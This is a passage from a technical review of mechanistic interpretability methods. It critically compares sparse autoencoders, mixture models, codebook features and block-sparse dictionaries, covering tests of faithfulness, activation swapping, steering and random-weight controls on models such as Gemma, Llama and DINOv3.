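The groups also have no clear boundaries. Happiness may be next to surprise, surprise next to shocking news, and shocking news next to crime. Each neighboring pair is clearly related, but happiness and crime are not. Someone who wants a single "emotions" feature has to decide where to stop, then check the combined group against independent examples of emotional text, as one would check a latent for absorption.

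## Testing whether the parts are ones the network uses

A decomposition can have sensible labels and come out the same on every run even if the network uses none of its parts. Testing whether the network uses them requires an intervention or a control. The three main tests are to put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions get, to change one part and check that only the intended behaviour changes, and to repeat the analysis on a control, such as a network with random weights.

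### Putting the reconstruction back

The researcher runs the network normally up to the chosen layer, replaces each activation there with its reconstruction, runs the later layers, and measures the prediction loss. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

An increase in loss is hard to judge on its own, because some layers matter more than others. Researchers therefore often report the share of the loss recovered, as in the earlier table of GPT-2 SAEs:

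$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

To remove an activation, Leask and colleagues replaced it with the mean activation, while Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced it with zeros. Zeros usually damage the network's performance more, which gives the same reconstruction a higher score, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.

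Unlike squared error, the loss measures an error only by its effect on later layers. It would therefore show that clustering failed on the two-number network in the first section.

A good loss doesn't validate the individual parts, though. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) call a similar loss "some evidence" of faithfulness. That evidence is limited because the later layers receive only the sum of the parts, so any two decompositions with the same reconstruction have the same loss. For example, PCA with as many directions as dimensions recovers all of the loss, even if none of its directions means anything.

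Shafran and colleagues report squared errors for their MFAs and k-means models, but not the loss of Gemma or Llama when run on the reconstructions. We therefore can't tell whether the MFA that narrowly beat the SAE at Gemma's layer 18 also preserves Gemma's predictions better. Their trained MFAs are public, so measuring this loss would take little work.

### A network trained to compute with codes

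The nearest case is older work on codebook features by Tamkin and colleagues. They inserted lists of vectors, called *codes*, after a transformer's attention heads or MLPs, then fine-tuned the whole network to work with them, instead of clustering the activations of a finished network.

At each list, the network computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code, keeps the $k$ most similar codes, and passes on their sum. This is clustering by angle when $k = 1$, and a dictionary whose coefficients are all 1 when $k$ is larger. Fine-tuning minimises the usual prediction loss plus a squared-error term that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace.

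| Parameters and text | Codes | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million, children's stories | None | 1.57 | 59.3% |
| 21 million, children's stories | Attention, $k = 8$ | 1.66 | 57.9% |
| 21 million, children's stories | MLP, $k = 100$ | 1.57 | 59.5% |
| 410 million, Wikipedia | None | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410 million, Wikipedia | Attention, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410 million, Wikipedia | Attention, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 46.7% |
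| 410 million, Wikipedia | MLP, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160 million, Wikipedia | None | 2.72 | 46.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest. There can be no drop on simple children's stories, but on Wikipedia, the 410-million-parameter network with eight codes per attention head performs about as well as an ordinary network with 160 million parameters. Reporting the percentage of loss recovered could make this drop look small. If removing the activations raised the loss by 8, an increase of 0.33 from using the codes would still count as 96% recovered.

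In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and fitted only the codes, and performance was significantly worse than when they also fine-tuned the network. This setup is closer to clustering an existing network, but it isn't quite the missing test, because they put codes at every layer and the errors could accumulate.

The network loses some accuracy, but researchers can be more certain that it uses the parts they find. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a machine with 100 states. Each state is written as two digits and can lead to ten others. With one code active in each list, they found codes that identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When they replaced the codes in the MLP layers with those for a different state, the network's predictions shifted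 almost entirely to the states that could follow the new one.

Changing the codes in one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, because several layers carry the same information. A test that edits a single layer can therefore miss a part that the network uses.

These codes are almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the MLPs can pass nothing else on. But they describe the fine-tuned network, which was worse at the task than the original. The original produced valid transitions 96.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the fine-tuned version with one code per list.

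Oldfield and colleagues train a replacement for one MLP at a time and leave the rest of the network unchanged. For each token, their *Mixture of Decoders* selects a few linear maps from tens of thousands, and each map comes to specialise in a group of similar tokens. In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than earlier sparse replacements. This is encouraging for local models of what a layer computes. It isn't evidence about whether regions of the residual stream are good units, because the replacement approximates the MLP's input-output function, not a set of activations.

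### Swapping one part between two inputs

If a decomposition has a part that seems to represent the country a city is in, researchers can test this by running the network on a sentence about Paris and another about Tokyo, and copying that part from Tokyo's activation into Paris's. If the part represents only the country, the network should now output Japan as the country Paris is in, which tests *cause*, but still output French as the language people speak there, which tests *isolation*.

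This is the idea behind RAVEL, which covers the continent, country and language of an entity. It is one of two tasks that Shafran and colleagues took from MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. The other, MCQA, uses multiple-choice questions to test for a *positional pointer*, the network's record of where the correct option is in the list. For example, if the pointer for "second option" replaces the one for "fourth option", the network should answer with the letter that labels the second option in the question it is answering.

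*Desiderata-based masking* (DBM) uses labelled examples to choose a small set of a decomposition's parts that have the desired effect when swapped. PCA, SAEs and MFAs find their parts without labels, but need labels to select which ones to swap. Without a decomposition, DBM chooses among the activation's own coordinates. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses the labels to learn new directions for the task. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent.

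| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
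| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA scores 4 to 15 points higher than the SAE in all eight rows, and even beats DAS on continents. On MCQA, DAS scores well above every other method.

The comparison with SAEs isn't fair. Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs on the benchmark's own training data, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. They tried two ranks with each size and reported the best combination. The SAE scores come from the MIB paper, which used large general-purpose SAEs that weren't fitted to these inputs. The masking also differed, because the MFA version first chooses the most likely region and then masks only that region's identity and coordinates. A fairer test would fit SAEs to the same training data, or use the MFAs with thousands of regions that Shafran and colleagues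 had already trained on general text.

Two further experiments tested which parts of the MFA account for its scores. On Gemma, Shafran and colleagues restricted the mask to centroids. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, at 86 for continents, 64 for languages and 59 for countries, but the MCQA score fell from 80 to 39. They also replaced the mixture with a single factor model of the same rank, which has loadings but no choice of region. It matched the MFA on RAVEL, but on MCQA it scored 35.0% for Gemma and 34.8% for Llama.

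Shafran and colleagues conclude from the centroid result that regions capture the RAVEL variables, but a model with no regions to choose from did just as well. Either a few dozen positions or a few global directions are enough for this task, so the task can't be used to determine which is the better description.

They take the MCQA result as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. I don't think it shows that, because PCA has no local structure and still scored 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, where it beat the MFA. The single factor model had at most 50 directions, so it may have failed because it had too few, not because they were global. Testing it with several hundred directions would show which explanation is right.

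From layer 14 of Llama to the last layer, the MFA's continent score is always 81 or 82. The SAE and DBM scores rise and then fall, and in the last layer the two methods have the same score on countries (50.7) and the same score on languages (55.9). We would expect this if neither swap still affected the output. An edit that does nothing fails the cause tests but passes the isolation tests, which gives about 50% if the two count equally, and a little more when both cities share the attribute. It isn't clear why the MFA's swap keeps working where the others stop, so someone should rerun all the methods with the same swapping code.

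The MCQA scores by layer are easier to interpret. Between layers 16 and 17 of Gemma, the score rises from 36% to 80% for the MFA, from 37% to 78% for PCA and from 44% to 65% for the SAE. Llama shows a similar jump between the same two layers. All the methods therefore show the pointer appearing at the same place, even though they divide the activation into very different parts.

### Steering towards a centroid

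In their steering experiments, which try to push the network's text towards a topic, Shafran and colleagues compared MFA centroids with SAE atoms, but they didn't use them in the same way. With an atom $d$ and a centroid $\mu$, the new activations are

$$x + \alpha d \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha \mu,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. An atom is a direction, so they add it. A centroid is a position, so they move the activation part of the way there.

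They sampled 250 parts for each model and layer. For each part, they had the network continue "I think that" eight times at each of several strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched the part's description. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength. For SAE atoms, they also tried the opposite direction and kept the better result.

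On Gemma, the median score for MFA centroids was roughly double that for SAE atoms. On Llama it was about a third higher, though layer 8 was an exception and lowered the average. Using more regions did not consistently improve the score. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a method that learns a direction from labelled examples, beat both SAEs and MFAs. The prompt only needed a sentence stating the topic, so anyone who can name the topic has little reason to steer with a centroid.

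The MFA scored higher because it matched the topic better, though it was less fluent. At Gemma's layer 18, fluency was 0.85 to 0.90 for the MFAs and 1.00 for the SAE. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower rating, so a better topic rating can outweigh a loss of fluency. For example, a fluency of 1 and a topic rating of 0.1 give a score of 0.18, while 0.85 and 0.3 give 0.44.

Moving towards a centroid also erases part of the original state. If two prompts produce activations $x$ and $x'$, the difference between them after the move is $(1 - \alpha)(x - x')$. Half of the difference remains at $\alpha = 0.5$, and a fifth remains at 0.8, the strongest setting. Adding an atom leaves the difference unchanged. The later layers can still get some of the lost information from earlier positions in the text, but the loss could matter in a long conversation, where the activation may carry the question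 or the speaker's tone. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because "I think that" has almost no content to lose.

To choose between the two kinds of intervention, Shafran and colleagues tried both on 100 other parts of each type at Gemma's layer 18. The table gives mean scores.

| Parts | Adding a vector | Moving part of the way |
|---|---|---|
| SAE atoms | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| Centroids of the 32,000-region MFA | 0.124 | 0.24 |

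Which method does better depends on the intervention. It is reasonable to compare each method with its best intervention, but the gap is then only 0.045. With standard deviations of about 0.2, that is roughly one and a half standard errors, so this smaller experiment doesn't confirm the advantage. The medians in the main experiment differ far more, perhaps because many SAE atoms hardly steer the model while a few steer it very well.

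The topic rating also depends on the descriptions, because a broad topic is easier to match than a narrow one. The SAE descriptions came from a public database, while Shafran and colleagues wrote theirs with their own procedure.

A perfect steering score would show that steering to a position is enough to produce a topic, but not that the network uses the region as a unit, because a single activation from a text about films might work just as well as the centroid of a film region. Using randomly chosen activations as targets would show how much the clustering adds. Steering is also a weaker test than swapping because it doesn't check that everything else stays the same.

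### Networks with random weights

If a method finds equally impressive parts in trained and untrained networks, it must be picking up something other than what the trained network learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some of these copies kept the trained token embeddings. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred.

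A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in passages activated the latent. In the largest model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the random-vector control were near chance. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

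The likely reason is that a random network still passes on its input. If the input is a sparse sum $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are atoms and $z$ holds their coefficients, then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $(WD)z$, another sparse sum with the same coefficients but different atoms. An SAE trained on a random network can therefore find a latent for a particular word, such as *candle*, and "the word *candle*" is an accurate explanation of that latent. Heap and colleagues also found that the outputs of random MLPs can be easier to reconstruct sparsely than their inputs, so the network may add some apparent structure.

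Heap and colleagues did separate the trained and random networks with a different measure, the entropy of the tokens that activate each latent most strongly. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later latents represent more abstract things. In random networks, it tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth. The seed test from the previous section also separated trained from random networks.

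Heap and colleagues' result concerns the average explanation score, which can be high for both trained and random networks even if the latents are very different. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. A large gap between trained and random networks would show that training had changed what the method finds, but it wouldn't prove that the trained network uses the parts.

They tested only SAEs, but clusters should be at least as vulnerable. A random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so k-means would probably produce tidy clusters for individual words. Narrow MFA regions, such as the one for "National", are therefore weak evidence of anything learned. Regions for broad themes, such as film genres, are more promising evidence, but a random network might produce them too. Its attention still mixes in earlier tokens, and if the embeddings are trained,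 a mixture of film words may land near other mixtures of film words. The direct test is to fit the same MFA to a copy of Llama with random weights, then compare the share of broad regions, the token entropy and the interpretability scores with those from the real Llama.

### Dictionaries with random atoms

One can also keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with atoms fixed at random directions, SAEs with fixed encoder weights, and "soft-frozen" SAEs whose atoms could move only slightly. They report that these controls match ordinary SAEs on explanations, on *sparse probing* (predicting a concept from one or a few latents) and on RAVEL, where a soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and an ordinary one 0.72. They conclude that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

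However, soft-frozen atoms can still move considerably. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given feature among 73,728 random atoms would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an atom has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but an atom doesn't need to be that close to be useful.

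This is clearer when their results for one type of SAE are sorted by how far an atom is free to move from its starting direction. The second column is the highest similarity an atom can reach with a feature perpendicular to that direction.

| Required similarity to random start | Highest similarity to such a feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
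| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| None (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Sparse probing barely distinguishes the models, probably because some of 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. RAVEL distinguishes them more clearly. Its score is the average of cause and isolation, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Truly frozen atoms score 0.06 above that baseline, and ordinary ones score 0.22 above it. Most of the improvement appears as soon as the atoms are allowed to change slightly, which suggests that the small learned part of each atom accounts for most of the gain.

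The same floor explains the scores at Gemma's layer 19, where nearly every SAE, frozen or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Korznikov and colleagues count this as another case of random controls performing about as well as trained SAEs. More likely, none of the edits had much effect at that layer, so the comparison there reveals little about learned atoms.

A partly trained SAE is another useful control, since a good score should improve as the SAE learns. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, followed SAEs through training and found that two editing scores fell. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one category, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other categories are less affected. *Spurious correlation removal* trains a classifier on biased examples, then removes latents to reduce the bias.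 Both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. When they removed 10, the usual setting, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of four SAEs.

Both tests also measure a separate classifier's answers rather than the network's own output, so even a reliable version would show only that the latents carry information a classifier can use. RAVEL measures the text the network produces next, and it was far more repeatable. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times, the RAVEL score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. However, Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features, because it needs a real language model.

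Clusters need a control of this kind too. The simplest would use randomly chosen activations as centroids and fit only the local directions. If these regions did as well as fitted ones at swapping, steering and preserving the network's predictions, the success would come from using real activations as reference points rather than from finding the right boundaries.

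## Using sums of low-dimensional blocks

Block-sparse models divide a dictionary into *blocks* of a few directions each and reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few active blocks. Like a local model, they give each part several directions instead of the single direction in an ordinary dictionary. They can also add parts together as a dictionary does, whereas a local model can use only one at a time. For the word "Tuesday" in a contract, one block could represent the day of the week, with the position inside it identifying Tuesday, and another could represent the legal setting.

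### Why the penalty falls on whole blocks

Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from an assumption about how activations arise. Suppose an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional sets, such as circles or curved surfaces, plus some noise. If each set lies in a subspace spanned by the $r$ columns of a matrix $D_g$, then

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon.$$

Here $S$ lists the sets that are present, $z_g$ holds the $r$ coordinates of the point from set $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. Suppose also that each block is active independently with probability $p$, and that an active block's coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume $V$. An inactive block then contributes a factor of $1-p$ to the prior probability of the code, and an active one contributes $p/V$. Combining this with the probability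 of the noise, the most probable code minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \ln \frac{(1-p)V}{p}.$$

The penalty depends on how many blocks are active, not on where the activation lies inside them. It is larger for bigger blocks because $V$ is larger. For example, with $p$ at 1% and coordinate vectors up to 10 noise standard deviations long, $\lambda$ is $7.6\sigma^2$ for a block with one direction and $15.4\sigma^2$ for a block with four. Four separate atoms would have a total penalty of $30.4\sigma^2$, so a single block gives a smaller penalty if its directions are usually needed together. The exact values are somewhat arbitrary because the argument compares a probability with a density, which makes $\lambda$ depend on the units of the coordinates.

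Finding the best set of blocks exactly is intractable in general. Practical models instead use an encoder to compute coordinates for every block, then keep the blocks whose coordinate vectors $z_g$ have the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$. Length is a natural criterion because rotating the directions inside a block changes the coordinates but not their length, as with the loadings of an MFA. A block with coordinates (3, 4), which have length 5, ranks above one with coordinates (4.5, 0), although the second has the largest single coordinate.

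The coordinates can be negative, so one block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) covers the whole circle from the earlier example. The length of the block's contribution is 1 at every angle, and the coordinates give the angle. Fel and colleagues therefore treat the length as a measure of whether a concept is present and the coordinates as its value. They choose axes for the coordinates by applying PCA to the block's contributions.

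This reading can fail for shapes that pass through the origin. If a block represents temperature on a line from −2 to 2, the block's vector for a mild day has a length near zero, so the block looks absent even though the text is about temperature.

### Four block models

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues introduced three block-sparse models, and Dalili and Mahdavi introduced a similar one, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA).

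| Model | Encoder | Constraint or penalty | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Has its own weights | A limit on the size of each decoder block | Number of blocks, block size, number active |
| Grassmannian | The decoder's directions, times one learned scale | Perpendicular directions of length 1 in each block | Number of blocks, block size, number active |
| Group Lasso | Has its own weights | A penalty on the sum of block lengths | Number of blocks, block size, penalty weight |
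| SASA | Has its own weights | A penalty that favours fewer directions per block | Number of blocks, block size, number active, penalty weight |

The vanilla model is the closest to a TopK SAE. With a block size of 1, it is a TopK SAE whose coefficients can be negative. Without the limit on decoder blocks, the model could make a block's directions shorter and its coordinates larger, which would distort the selection.

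The Grassmannian model has no separate encoder weights, so it computes coordinates from dot products alone. Dot products overcount when active blocks overlap, just as they do when atoms overlap. The single learned scale can correct for overlap only on average.

The Group Lasso model learns a threshold for each block and subtracts it from the block's length. With a threshold of 1, the coordinates (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2), so the block's length falls from 5 to 4 and its direction stays the same. The number of active blocks can vary from one activation to the next, but the user has to adjust the penalty to get the desired average number. Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only while too many blocks are active.

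SASA selects blocks as the vanilla model does, but adds a penalty on each block's *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values of the product of its encoder and decoder. This works like an L1 penalty on how strongly the block transmits each direction, so it can remove directions that contribute little. On synthetic data, the penalty reduced the effective number of directions from 7.1 to 4.2 in blocks matched to one-dimensional features, and left it at 7.9 in blocks matched to eight-dimensional ones. The penalty is useful, but 4.2 is still more than the one direction that a one-dimensional feature needs.

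Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that this objective can favour keeping a feature whole. They consider a single feature whose values fill a sphere, with one active block that has at least as many directions as the feature. If the penalty isn't too large, every optimal solution sends almost all of the feature's values to one block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. An L1 penalty instead favours splitting the feature. The proof doesn't cover several features at once, where a learned encoder might select the wrong blocks.

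### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested whether their models could recover shapes from synthetic activations. They placed 128 components in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen components, with no noise added.

For each component, they found the block whose activity best predicted the component's presence, then measured how much of the variance in the component's contribution the block reconstructed. For the SAE, they used as many atoms as the component had dimensions. They also tested the MFA and SMixAE, an architecture that Francel proposed in 2026 for finding curved shapes in language models. SMixAE encodes an activation using small "experts" that each have a few coordinates.

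| Method | Average R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle given the true active subspaces | 0.99 | – |
| Three block-sparse models | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE could use negative coefficients here, so a restriction to positive values can't explain its low score.

Fel and colleagues repaired the MFA by keeping the subspaces it had learned but selecting several for each activation, instead of one, and solving for all their coordinates together, with an optional round of further training. This raised its score to 0.88, which suggests that the MFA had learned useful subspaces. But the repaired version is no longer a mixture model, and they call it a heuristic. For SMixAE, they allowed negative coordinates and selected the longest blocks separately for each activation, which raised its score to 0.85.

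The test favours block models because its data are sums of points from low-dimensional subspaces, the structure block models are built to represent. The best vanilla model used four active blocks with four directions each, which suits data with four active components of at most three dimensions each. Data generated by choosing one region at a time would have suited the published MFA better. The test therefore shows that block models can recover this kind of structure, but not that real activations have it.

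### Description length on a vision model

Fel and colleagues used real activations from DINOv3, a vision model that represents each patch of an image with 768 numbers. They trained 96 versions of each block-sparse model, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 1 to 32 directions per block and 8 to 64 active blocks. Larger blocks always improved reconstruction, so the researchers compared description lengths instead.

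Their description length counts the bits needed to store the code and the dictionary and to correct the remaining error to an agreed accuracy. To choose that accuracy, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and checked how well simple classifiers still worked. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until explained variance fell to about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90%.

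Choosing blocks takes fewer bits than choosing directions individually because one index identifies several directions. Choosing 16 of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks takes about 164 bits, while choosing any 48 of the same 24,576 directions separately takes about 497. But the block model has to use directions in fixed groups.

At 80% explained variance, the Grassmannian model gave its shortest descriptions with two to four directions per block, and larger dictionaries favoured smaller blocks. The vanilla model's best block size was between one and three. Where it was one, larger blocks did not shorten the description, so the claim that all three models beat SAEs needs some qualification. Description length changed little around the best block size, and Fel and colleagues advise trusting the general trend more than any particular block size.

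The comparison between block models and the MFA depends on how one measures the length of the MFA's code. The code is very long if it includes small responsibilities for many regions. Keeping only the most likely region made it much shorter and hardly changed the explained variance, so block models should be compared with this shorter version.

Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the blocks used by computing each block's *stable rank*, which is its total variance divided by the variance along its main direction. The average was between two and four, even when blocks had 16 directions. They conclude that DINOv3's concepts have about three dimensions on average.

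However, they also report *effective rank*, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread across directions. By that measure, 16-direction blocks used about 10 dimensions in the vanilla and Grassmannian models and about three in the Group Lasso model. Effective rank can be this much higher than stable rank if a block has one strong direction and many weak ones. For example, a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.15 along each of 15 others gives a stable rank of 3.25 and an effective rank of about 12. "Two to four dimensions" therefore describes the dominant variation and may leave out a lot of weaker variation.

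A simple property can also take up more dimensions than its shape suggests. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, but a single 16-direction block responded to curves at every orientation. About 59% of the block's variance followed a circle as the curve turned, 18% followed a pattern that repeats twice per turn, and 12% followed one that repeats three times. Each of the three patterns occupies a plane, so together they need six dimensions. A control with random noise had 0.04% of its variance in each repeating pattern, so the repeating patterns aren't an artefact of the analysis.

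### Blocks in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of SAE on GPT-2, giving every model 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active coefficients. SASA's directions were grouped into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active. Besides first letters, they tested ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours. The table compares SASA with the best SAE on each measure.

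| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Explanation score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA lost about four times as much of GPT-2's prediction quality as the best SAE. Its explanation score was also lower, perhaps because a block containing several related values is harder to describe in a sentence.

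The reduction in first-letter absorption is the most convincing benefit, because that test scored individual coordinates for every model. The test on concept families favours SASA, because it scored whole SASA blocks but individual SAE latents.

The test of identifying members, such as which weekday a text mentions, also favours SASA. It compared one six-direction block with up to six SAE latents, but the latents were selected by how well each detected the whole family. If weekdays are equally common, a perfect Monday latent has an F1 score of only 0.25 as a weekday detector, so this selection would tend to exclude the latents that distinguish one day from another. Choosing the six latents that best identify the members would make the comparison fairer.

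There is also some evidence that a language model uses the subspaces SASA finds. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of Mistral-7B's activation that lay in a month block, the probability of a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, while a random control left it unchanged. In other prompts, adding a vector from the block raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. These results show that the subspace affects predictions of month names, but not whether it also affects other predictions.

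### Grouping latents after training

An SAE may already contain the directions that a block would use, but it doesn't specify which latents belong together. Instead of training a new model, one can try to group the existing latents.

How to do this depends on how the SAE represents the shape. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues also describe two kinds of tiling. In *shattering*, different parts of the shape use almost entirely different latents. In *dilution*, the active sets overlap, but no small group covers the whole shape. The SAEs they trained on Llama-3.1-8B showed dilution.

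Similar atoms are a poor guide to which latents belong together. Capture can use perpendicular atoms, and shattering can use atoms that point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an *Ising model*, borrowed from physics, to the pattern of active and inactive latents. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, the probability of a pattern is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

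The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active, and the couplings $J_{ij}$ account for direct relationships between pairs. Latents that capture a shape together have positive couplings, while latents that shatter it, such as one for Monday and one for Tuesday, have negative couplings. The negative couplings arise because each latent tends to be inactive when the other is active. Dilution gives a mixture of both, so the method looks for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign.

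Detecting negative couplings takes a lot of data. If two independent latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens, we would expect them to be active together about once in a million tokens, so seeing no joint activations in a sample that size is only weak evidence that they exclude each other. In 500 million tokens we would expect about 500 joint activations, so seeing none would be strong evidence.

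In a small test on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether latents belong together, using only the top three latents for each of three shapes (colours, days and temperatures). Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when another is) separated the groups best, while cosine similarity between atoms failed. Without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the results.

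In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) used clustering to look for simplices, which are triangles and their higher-dimensional versions. Earlier work found that small transformers trained on sequences with three hidden states can represent the probabilities of those states as positions in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, so a 70%, 20% and 10% split is a point near the first corner. Representing more than three states this way requires a higher-dimensional simplex.

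Levinson looked for such shapes in Gemma-2-9B by grouping the 16,384 atoms of a Gemma Scope SAE with *k-subspace clustering*. This works like k-means, but represents each cluster by a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centroid, so atoms with different directions can be in the same cluster if they share a subspace. But when a feature has only as many atoms as dimensions, a good fit is little evidence that the atoms belong together. Any two atoms span a plane, for example, whether or not they are related.

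A neural network then fitted a simplex to each group's contribution to the activations. This gave 13 promising groups of 4 to 26 latents each. Levinson tested whether position in the simplex predicted next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed, on examples near the simplex's corners, in its interior or both. None of the three control groups of randomly chosen latents passed.

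This is weak evidence for belief geometry. If real and control groups were equally likely to pass, all five successes would fall among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. The test also compares a position with at least two coordinates against one latent, so any useful combination of latents could pass. Regression on two or more latents would be a better baseline.

The steering results are also inconclusive. The best real group, which seems to represent grammatical person, scored 0.419, but one control group reached 0.358. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary and says other correlated features could explain them.

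### A small SAE as a clustering

An SAE with very few latents can also act as a clustering itself. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026, first released in October 2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 5 to 50 latents to sort the steps in language models' written reasoning. They averaged the activations over each sentence so that each latent would represent a type of step, such as checking a result, instead of a particular word. The number of latents sets the number of categories, and $k$ limits how many categories a sentence can have.

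Venhoff and colleagues chose the number of latents by having a language model judge whether the categories covered the sentences, could be recognised from their descriptions and were distinct from one another. The average score levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories, although they chose between 5 and 15 for individual models.

These categories were much more reproducible than the latents of large SAEs. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-latent SAE with five random seeds. On average, 93.3% of the latents in one run had a match in another. An SAE with only 15 latents has to use them to cover the main differences between sentences, so it has fewer ways to divide up detail than a large SAE does.

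They also tested whether the categories were useful for influencing a model's behaviour. For each category, they trained a steering vector for an ordinary language model. They ran this model alongside a version trained to reason, and steered the ordinary model only where the two predicted different next tokens. The SAE's most active latent determined which vector to use.

For two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 77% of the gap in mathematical accuracy. Choosing categories at random recovered only 20–28%, so the SAE's choice of category was informative. But the steering vectors were trained separately, so the result doesn't show that the SAE's own atoms are directions the model uses.

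### When blocks are worth using

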